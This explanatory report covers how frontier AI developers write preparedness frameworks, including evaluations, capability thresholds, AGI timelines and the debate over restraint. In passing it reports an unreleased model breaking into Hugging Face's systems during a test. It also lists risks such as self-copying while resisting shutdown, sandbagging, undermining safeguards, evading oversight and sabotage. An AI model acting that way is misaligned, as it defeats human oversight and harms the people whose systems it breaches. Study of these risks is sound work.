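# How frontier AI developers prepare for systems that match or exceed human performance

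## What is a preparedness framework, and where did the idea come from?

A preparedness framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which abilities would make one of its models dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. Most companies that write these documents are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) published the earliest frameworks.

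The frameworks deal mainly with severe harm, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help, a cyberattack on a power grid, or a model that works against its own developers. Companies mostly handle lesser problems under other rules. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. "Preparedness Framework", when capitalized, refers to OpenAI's document. The first frameworks were voluntary, but California now requires large developers to publish one.

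The core of most preparedness frameworks is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model can do some dangerous thing, a matching safeguard will be in place before a stated step, usually the model's release. This form suits a field in which nobody can say when a given ability will arrive, because a developer can state in advance how it would respond without predicting the date.

### One commitment, from test to decision

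Google DeepMind's first framework, dated 17 May 2024, is out of date, but it is short and shows clearly how a preparedness framework works. Its treatment of cyberattacks is a good example.

Google DeepMind (2024) began by choosing four areas of risk to track: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In each area, its staff looked for the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and then for the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. That set is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer should add more safeguards. Google DeepMind calls it a Critical Capability Level. One of its two cybersecurity thresholds was the ability to fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security. People with modest skills can already carry out such attacks, but the company worried that automation would make them much cheaper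 and let an attacker run them at scale.

The developer then runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm or cause it by itself. An evaluation for the cyber threshold might have the model attack a mock company network and record how far it gets unaided. Google DeepMind planned to test each time a model's "effective compute" had grown sixfold, and also after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Effective compute is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling the computing power and tripling the efficiency would trigger another round of tests.

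A model could become dangerous between rounds of testing, so the company planned "early warning evaluations". Passing one would signal that a model, though still some way short of the threshold, might reach it before the next round. It is hard to decide how early the warning should come, as Anthropic found. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the threshold. Anthropic dropped that figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluations was too immature for confident predictions about the size of the buffer. It also stopped relying on a fixed list of tests. Its staff would instead have to argue, from the best evidence available at the time, that a model was still far enough from the threshold.

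A low score on an evaluation is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Getting the best performance out of a model, through tools, prompts or extra training, is called elicitation, and testers can easily do too little of it. Anthropic (2026), in its log of policy changes, reports that in the policy's first year it found some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, but these techniques are among the first that a determined misuser would try.

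Many thresholds concern what a person could do with the model's help. For these, the quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes how companies define "without it". OpenAI's baseline for biological and chemical threats is the set of tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline matters because if developers compared each new model only with the one before it, a long series of small improvements could pass the threshold without any single release seeming to do so.

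If the model passed the early warning test for cyberattacks, Google DeepMind would draw up a response plan and choose safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk. It sorted these safeguards into two kinds.

- Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights may be able to strip out whatever protections the developer trained in. The company described five levels, from ordinary measures such as multi-factor login up to systems in which its own staff generally can't reach the weights at all.
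- Deployment safeguards govern what users can get out of the model. They include training it to refuse, filtering requests for misuse and monitoring how people use it. Here there were four levels, and the highest called for high confidence that nobody could reach the dangerous ability at all. Google DeepMind described the technical means of getting there as an open research problem.

In May 2024, the company had not yet matched the thresholds to the levels, leaving that for later versions. It had specified what would trigger a response but said much less about how strong the response would have to be, which is a large gap in an if-then commitment.

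If the safeguards were not ready in time, Google DeepMind would put further deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early warning tests. The second option is reasonable in itself, since crude tests will sometimes give false positives, but it means that a positive test did not commit the company to stopping. The company's firm commitments were that no model would reach the threshold without appropriate security, and that no model that had reached it would be released to users without appropriate deployment safeguards.

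Finally, someone has to review the results and decide what to do. Under Anthropic's current policy, a designated staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant training and release decisions and interprets the policy where it calls for judgment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions at the company, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. All of these people are within the company or on the board above it.

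OpenAI had to act on a commitment of this kind in 2026. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that a new model, Astra, met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two in its framework. Astra was the first OpenAI model placed at that level. Critical requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model, whereas most of the safeguards for the lower threshold, "High", are required at release.

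### From one proposal to the Seoul commitments

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". Scaling means training ever larger models with ever more computing power, and METR proposed that a developer should scale only as far as its safeguards could handle.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. Looking back in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. The policy arranged those measures in steps called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could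 not put adequate measures in place before its models reached the next level. (At first "ASL" could mean either the model or its safeguards. Since October 2024 Anthropic has used it only for the safeguards.)

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a version marked "beta". Its stated purpose was to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models (OpenAI, 2023). Forecasting is the unusual item in that list, since it gives a company more time to build safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind's framework came five months later and was also provisional. The company called it exploratory and aimed to have it in operation by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to materialize.

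In the same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to evaluate their models for severe risks, put the necessary safeguards in place, and publish protocols explaining how they would do both. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies by then, so the other thirteen still had to write theirs. METR described the commitments as high-level objectives, which the three existing frameworks set out in more detail. Four more companies joined later.

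By December 2025, METR had found twelve published frameworks. Twenty companies had signed up, so at least eight of them had not produced a document that METR counted.

### Who has a framework, and what is in it

Developers have revised the three oldest frameworks at different rates. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. Google DeepMind lists four versions on its website, the newest from April 2026. OpenAI has revised its framework less often. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in the framework, much of which was written in 2023. An unreleased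 OpenAI model had also recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but OpenAI said the new measures were not solely a response to that.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is easy to confuse with its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published the latter in May 2026 to show how its practices line up with new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Microsoft's framework is also titled Frontier Governance Framework.

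METR's comparison identifies nine recurring elements in the frameworks. The last column below shows how many each company's document contained in December 2025.

| Company | Document | Version and date | METR's nine elements, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 9 (version 2.2) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | 9 |
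| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | 9 (version 3.0) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | as of December 2025 | 9 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | as of December 2025 | 9 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | as of December 2025 | 9 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | as of December 2025 | 8 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | as of December 2025 | 7 |
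| xAI | Risk Management Framework | as of December 2025 | 6 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | as of December 2025 | 5 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | as of December 2025 | 5 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | as of December 2025 | 4 |

METR's list includes no Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, and it doesn't include the French developer Mistral. METR had no framework from any of them to compare in December 2025, though they may have internal rules or may have published some since.

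All twelve documents include safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and a plan for updating the text. Every company except Naver undertook to protect its model weights. Only nine companies gave conditions for halting a release, and only eight gave conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI covered only release, while Magic and NVIDIA covered only development.

Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not, and it is hard to see how an if-then commitment works without one. The rarest element was elicitation, with only seven companies saying they would try to bring out a model's full abilities in testing. Magic and xAI set thresholds but did not commit to elicitation, and METR notes that both rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. That seems to me a bad combination, because a capable model can score below a threshold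 if the test doesn't bring out its full abilities.

METR's tally also records only whether an element is present, which is an easy standard to meet. xAI gets credit for thresholds in a document that describes the metrics and procedures it "may utilize". Anthropic's entry for halting development is based on its May 2025 policy. Since Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, its commitments to delay have depended partly on what its competitors do.

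## Why do developers say they must prepare for AI that matches or exceeds people?

Preparedness frameworks deal largely with models that nobody has built yet. Developers plan ahead because they expect to build AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, and because they think some of the damage it could cause would be too great to wait for and learn from.

### What counts as human-level AI

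AI that roughly matches human performance is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Google DeepMind's researchers compare AI systems with skilled people. In 2023 they set out five levels of AGI. The lowest, "Emerging", matches unskilled people, as METR notes in a comparison of definitions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) builds the company's plan for severe risks around Level 4, which it calls Exceptional AGI. A system at this level matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

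A system could reach Level 4 and still fall short of OpenAI's definition. It might outperform 99% of professionals at many tasks but need a person to set up each one and check the result, which would make it exceptional but not highly autonomous. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, thinks "human-level" is too vague to be useful because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the best people. Under this definition, a system could be far better than people in some respects and still not be AGI.

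Superintelligence is the next step up, and its definitions are looser. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by chief executive Sam Altman and two of his co-founders, uses the word for "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI" but gives no test for it. In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues expect their methods for supervising AI to work on systems moderately more capable than the supervisor, but they leave the risks specific to superintelligence to later research because nobody yet knows what abilities it would have.

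### The argument in five premises

Pieced together from the companies' own documents, the argument runs like this:

1. Nothing known stops AI at the human level. Shah and colleagues see no "fundamental blockers" that would hold the current way of building AI to what people can do.
2. It may arrive soon. The same researchers find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. In 2023 OpenAI thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years.
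3. Safeguards take time to build. Shah and colleagues therefore want work on them to begin before anyone has clear evidence of the dangerous abilities.
4. Some harms cannot be undone, so waiting for proof is too late. "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive," OpenAI wrote.
5. Others will build it anyway, so careful developers should be at the front. According to OpenAI's Charter, the company must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough.

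Only the last of these is a reason to build anything.

### Is there a ceiling at the human level?

Shah and colleagues present evidence against the idea that AI progress will stop at the level of the best people. In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. They calculate that the program would have an expected win rate of 98.8% against him. (This figure is rough because the two ratings come from separate pools of players, but the program would clearly win.) They also cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, which predicts the shapes of proteins more accurately than the best scientists can, and note that AI systems have become steadily more general. Finally, they report that they searched for a principled argument that progress would stop at the level of the best people and found none, though they call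 this evidence "somewhat anecdotal".

AI can surpass people more easily at games, because every game has a winner and a program can improve by playing against itself. Most work has no such clear measure of success. A model that learns from human writing and judgments may have more trouble surpassing the people who supply them. This could slow progress in some fields, but it is not known to prevent models from doing so.

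Shah and colleagues note that even if AI's work were no better than people's, it could achieve things people can't by running at much larger scale and speed. For example, a program no better than a good human hacker would still be a new kind of threat if someone could run ten thousand copies of it day and night.

### How soon?

Shah and colleagues based their argument on the growth of the inputs to AI. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. A study they rely on examined whether electricity, chips, data or delays within the hardware would limit this growth, and concluded that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. Better algorithms had also been halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months.

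They were much less sure about dates. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, a shift of thirteen years in a single year. An analysis of 95 older predictions found that experts were no more accurate than anyone else, and that people often predicted AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

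Test results from 2026 make the early dates harder to dismiss. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the test in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem that every model had failed, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

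ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models on game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and the best score it recorded for models available then was 0.5%. By late July the best score was about 30%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's score in September depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works.

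The lower figure is the right one for comparing models, but it probably understates what a model could do in the world, since anyone using the model seriously will give it the best tools available. Neither figure shows that Astra is AGI, and the foundation said it was not claiming that. Both tests consist of self-contained problems with checkable answers, while the companies' definitions of AGI cover most of the work that people do.

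This gap between tests and jobs explains part of the disagreement among forecasters. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts partly on METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) put the doubling time at four to four and a half months. In spring 2026, METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours, at a 50% success rate, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon keeps doubling at that pace, 16 hours would become 160, about a month of full-time work, in 13 to 15 months. This projection can't be checked for now because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Even with a 160-hour horizon, a model would complete tasks of that length only half the time.

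*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and forecasters with strong track records, reports much later dates. The median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the expert panel gave a median probability of 80%. Combining that 80% with the experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under that condition gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050. The institute's definition requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would delay the date. The panel answered in April and May, before Astra's results. The institute has said that recent test scores suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

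So forecasts of a very long task horizon in 2027 and of AGI in 2050 could both be right. Preparing makes sense even if the earlier date is uncertain, as long as it is likely enough that having no safeguards ready would be reckless. Preparation is also urgent partly because AI might take over much of AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that this could speed up development as soon as 2027 (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

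### Why not wait for evidence?

With most technologies, waiting for evidence works well. Companies release a product in stages, watch for problems and fix what they find. Shah and colleagues call this "observe and mitigate" and think it is right for most AI risks too. They also warn against regulating too early, citing American airlines, where deregulation brought economic gains without making flying less safe.

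They make an exception for severe harm, meaning an incident large enough to significantly harm humanity. A self-driving car crash doesn't qualify, because fatal crashes already happen regularly. Their example of the right approach is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The scientists couldn't test this by setting off a bomb, so they had to rule it out by calculation first.

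The drawback of preparing early is that the safeguards rest on limited evidence, and some will turn out to be useless or disproportionate. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. They propose preparing for the abilities that foreseeable progress could bring and putting off the rest. This approach depends on what they call approximate continuity, which means that AI ability does not jump unless the computing power and research effort behind it do too. This assumption does not limit how fast progress can happen in calendar time. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to over 60% in six months. That rise might be continuous in their sense, but a developer that tested twice a year would have had almost no warning.

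OpenAI drew a somewhat different lesson from its own history. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) recalls that the company was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and calls this "a misplaced worry". The experience led OpenAI to iterative deployment, in which it releases each generation of models so that society can adjust before the next. This is close to "observe and mitigate", and it works for harms that appear in small forms first but does little against a harm whose first instance is a catastrophe. Altman seems to accept this, since he says iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy and gives a new pathogen as an example of a threat society should build defences against.

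It is harder to say how long safeguards take to develop, but some useful ones don't exist yet. Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that research on reading a model's internal workings did not yet let developers check whether a model was only pretending to be well behaved. They said developers could still argue that a model was unable to cause severe harm even if it tried, but that this argument "may stop applying soon". Seventeen months later, OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, where that argument is no longer much use.

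### The objection that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may matter as much as electricity, but not that this calls for drastic measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they distinguish four steps: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the decision to adopt them, and their spread through the economy. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. A hospital can't reorganise itself every time a new model comes out, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades, however quickly the models improve.

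Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can stay in control without any technical breakthrough. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves many points at which to step in. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in what people allow it to do, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. They regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In the subtitle of an essay listed in *At a glance*, they deny that any capability threshold will bring sudden impacts.

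Little of this contradicts the premise that AI can exceed human performance. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI far more advanced than today's, and they concede that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made "eerily accurate" predictions about the technology in 2021, though not about its social effects. They dispute the claim that more capable AI will lead to catastrophe. If they are right, developers and governments that plan for uncontrollable AI will give up large benefits and concentrate power.

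In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledged a gap in the argument from slow adoption, which is that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. In it, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They note that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years and that anyone could download them, yet defenders gained more, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect defenders to gain the advantage painlessly with AI, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended. They want governments to spend on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, because openly available models trail the best ones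 by only a few months and restrictions can't delay access for much longer than that.

They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but thinks AI's risks are abnormal because dangers can emerge that even its developers did not foresee. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the idea that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs.

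The critics' best evidence is the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which began during a test. The harm came before any release, and the limits that failed were outside the model, where Narayanan and Kapoor want them to be. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that running an agent with a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that the remedy is better containment. But then a developer needs safeguards during development and a way to tell which models require them, which is most of what a preparedness framework is for. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary testing before release among the less extraordinary measures, and think that if done well it could give defenders time to prepare. They object mainly to licensing and bans.

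### Who gains from talk of superintelligence?

Some critics think the companies' warnings are a form of advertising. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology's "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. An October 2026 opinion piece, ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, makes a similar point about "the commercial value of inevitability". It argues that if AI is unstoppable, questions about cost and accountability sound like resistance to progress, and the firms that promise the most become indispensable advisers on their own regulation. Sinha (2026), writing just after President Trump urged the United Nations to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, thinks the vocabulary misdirects public concern (*Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*).

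Companies gain from seeming both powerful and responsible, which is a good reason to check their claims against outside evidence. That doesn't make the claims false, and people with no AI product to sell believe several of them. Aguirre accepts that AI can pass the human level, that it may do so soon and that the result could be irreversible, and he concludes that the companies should stop. The Y2K date bug, which ITWeb gives as an example of exaggerated alarm, also fits the case for preparing fairly well. It was a repairable engineering problem, but repairing it took extensive testing and coordination before the deadline.

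The charge is a stronger objection to the claim that someone else will build such AI anyway. That claim gives developers an excuse for their own business, and each company that acts on it makes it more true for the others.

### What would justify building it?

If AI can surpass human performance, may do so soon, and could do irreversible harm before safeguards are ready, then somebody should prepare for it. This applies no matter who builds the AI, and even to a government or university that builds none. Building it is justified only if the benefits are worth the risk, rivals would probably build it anyway, and having a careful developer in the lead does more good than the harm it causes by speeding up the race. The preparations must also be good enough in time, which no framework can guarantee.

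OpenAI expects enormous gains from AI. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to the electrification of rural America. OpenAI also says that safety research depends on access to strong models, writing in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." In 2023, it argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

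Aguirre wants governments to block the development of AGI and superintelligence. He thinks a system with goals of its own and abilities beyond ours could not be a tool under anyone's control, and that many of the dangers, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, would remain even if it did what its makers wanted. He proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, strict liability for developers who combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and stricter rules for riskier systems. In place of AGI he wants "Tool AI", which could be very capable as long as it didn't combine all three traits. The Future of Life Institute's narrower Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, called for prohibiting superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it.

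One objection to a ban is that it would lead to deaths. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply in Persuasion to calls for a treaty, asks whether the fear of AI-designed viruses should stop people from building systems that could design vaccines against them. Aguirre answers that narrower tools can deliver most of those benefits. Nobody knows whether they can do so for the hardest problems, and the companies' case for AGI depends heavily on the assumption that they can't.

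OpenAI has never been entirely consistent about whether anyone can stop. In its Charter, it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The 2023 essay that called stopping so difficult also suggested an international agreement to limit how fast AI's abilities grow each year. By November 2026, the company was saying it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). All of these positions assume that developers can agree to hold back. Shah and colleagues are right that one company's restraint may accomplish little if a careless rival races ahead, but that is a reason to get the rival to stop as well.

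Whether governments could enforce such an agreement depends largely on chips. Aguirre thinks they could, because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that a single breakthrough in cheaper training could undo a system of restrictions. Even without a breakthrough, better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap on computing power, which is a problem for Aguirre. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, the cap will allow the equivalent of 64 times as much computing power after four years. Regulators would have to keep lowering it to hold AI at the same level.

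## Which capabilities do the frameworks track, and where are the thresholds?

OpenAI's preparedness framework tracks three capabilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI research that speeds up AI development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind track somewhat different lists. Even when companies track the same capability, they often set different thresholds for how much of it would be dangerous, so a model can exceed one company's threshold but not another's.

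### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI starts from a definition of severe harm. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses the term for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or for economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It then makes an ability a "Tracked Category" if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

1. Plausible: someone can describe a chain of causes that leads from the AI to the harm.
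2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the level in the definition.
4. Net new: people could not do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a workable remedy.

Biological weapons meet all five of OpenAI's criteria fairly easily. A model might coach a novice who then starts an outbreak, and OpenAI can test how well it coaches. The outbreak could kill thousands, the novice could not have caused it in 2021, and nobody can recall a virus once it spreads.

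Nuclear weapons are at least as deadly, but OpenAI doesn't track them, apparently more because the risk is hard to measure than because of how severe it is. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on legal requirements, that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so it can't fully study the risk by itself. A would-be bomb-maker also needs fissile material and special equipment.

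OpenAI therefore lists nuclear and radiological threats as a "Research Category", for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria for tracking. The Research Categories also include acting for long periods without human direction, surviving and self-copying while resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (performing differently in a test than in real use). The first version of the framework tracked autonomy as a single category. OpenAI split that category up in April 2025, and self-improvement was the only part it continued to track.

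The criteria keep the tracked list short, but they also leave out some serious dangers, sometimes because nobody knows how to measure them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher bar for severe harm than the definition in its Frontier Governance Framework, which includes risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would meet that definition but would not count as "severe" under the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure. Anthropic says "catastrophic risk" means dangers such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems, and it covers legal definitions in separate documents.

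In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, a tier below its Critical Capability Levels, to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The new tier covers significant risks that may appear earlier. The name is confusing because OpenAI uses "tracked" for its main list of capabilities.

### The thresholds side by side

OpenAI has two thresholds in each category, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones, although its policy doesn't use those labels. In the names Google uses, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

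The table paraphrases OpenAI's text of April 2025, Google's of April 2026 and Anthropic's of July 2026.

| Area | Threshold | What the model does | Human yardstick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI High | Gives meaningful help in creating known threats | A novice with basic relevant training and the tools of 2021 |
| | OpenAI Critical | Enables the development of a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish when connected to equipment | An expert using the model, or no human at all |
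| | Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly helps people make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree |
| | Anthropic CB-2 | Replaces the scarce expertise that now limits the development of new weapons, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | One of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
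| | Google CBRN uplift level 1 | Helps enough to add "expected harm at severe scale" | Actors with low to medium resources and no generative AI |
| | Google CBRN Tracked level | Helps enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | The limits on how far attackers can scale up today |
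| | OpenAI Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | No human help beyond, at most, a general goal |
| | Google cyber uplift level 1 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Attackers without generative AI |
| AI research | OpenAI High | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good assistant | A mid-career research engineer, against a 2024 baseline |
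| | OpenAI Critical | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A research scientist, or five times the pace of 2024 |
| | Anthropic automated R&D | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress | The whole research staff, or twice the past rate |
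| | Google acceleration level 1 | Has substantially accelerated AI progress through its use in development | Historical rates, with no stated multiple |
| | Google automation level 1 | Could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | A team of researchers |
| Manipulation | Google harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | None |
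| Loss of control | Anthropic high-stakes misalignment | Has enough access, trust and capacity for subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe | None |
| | Google stealth and situational awareness Tracked level | Understands its setting and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control | None |

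Meta and xAI use thresholds of a different kind. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes, and its highest threshold is for a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario leading to one. A model would not meet this threshold if attackers could already do the same thing by other means. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 limits how a finished system behaves. For example, the system should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. This rate is easy to check, but it measures how well the safeguards work and gives little indication of how dangerous the model would be without them.

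### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern existing weapons and people with basic technical training, but CB-1 covers using the weapon as well as making it. A model that could guide a student through making a known toxin, but couldn't help with spreading it, would reach High but probably not CB-1.

For new weapons, OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a new threat, while Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers a model that can replace the expert. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Without the model, the team would have to recruit a leading specialist, even if it had the best AI of 2023. A model that only made such specialists more productive might reach Critical but not CB-2, because the team would still have to recruit one. Anthropic revised CB-2 in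 May 2026 to match the threat more closely.

Google bases its threshold on expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from one in a thousand to three in a thousand. Expected harm then rises by 200 deaths a year. The threshold's wording, "additional expected harm at severe scale", can be read in two ways. The increase meets the threshold if "severe" describes the attack, but perhaps not if it describes the 200 expected deaths.

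### AI research

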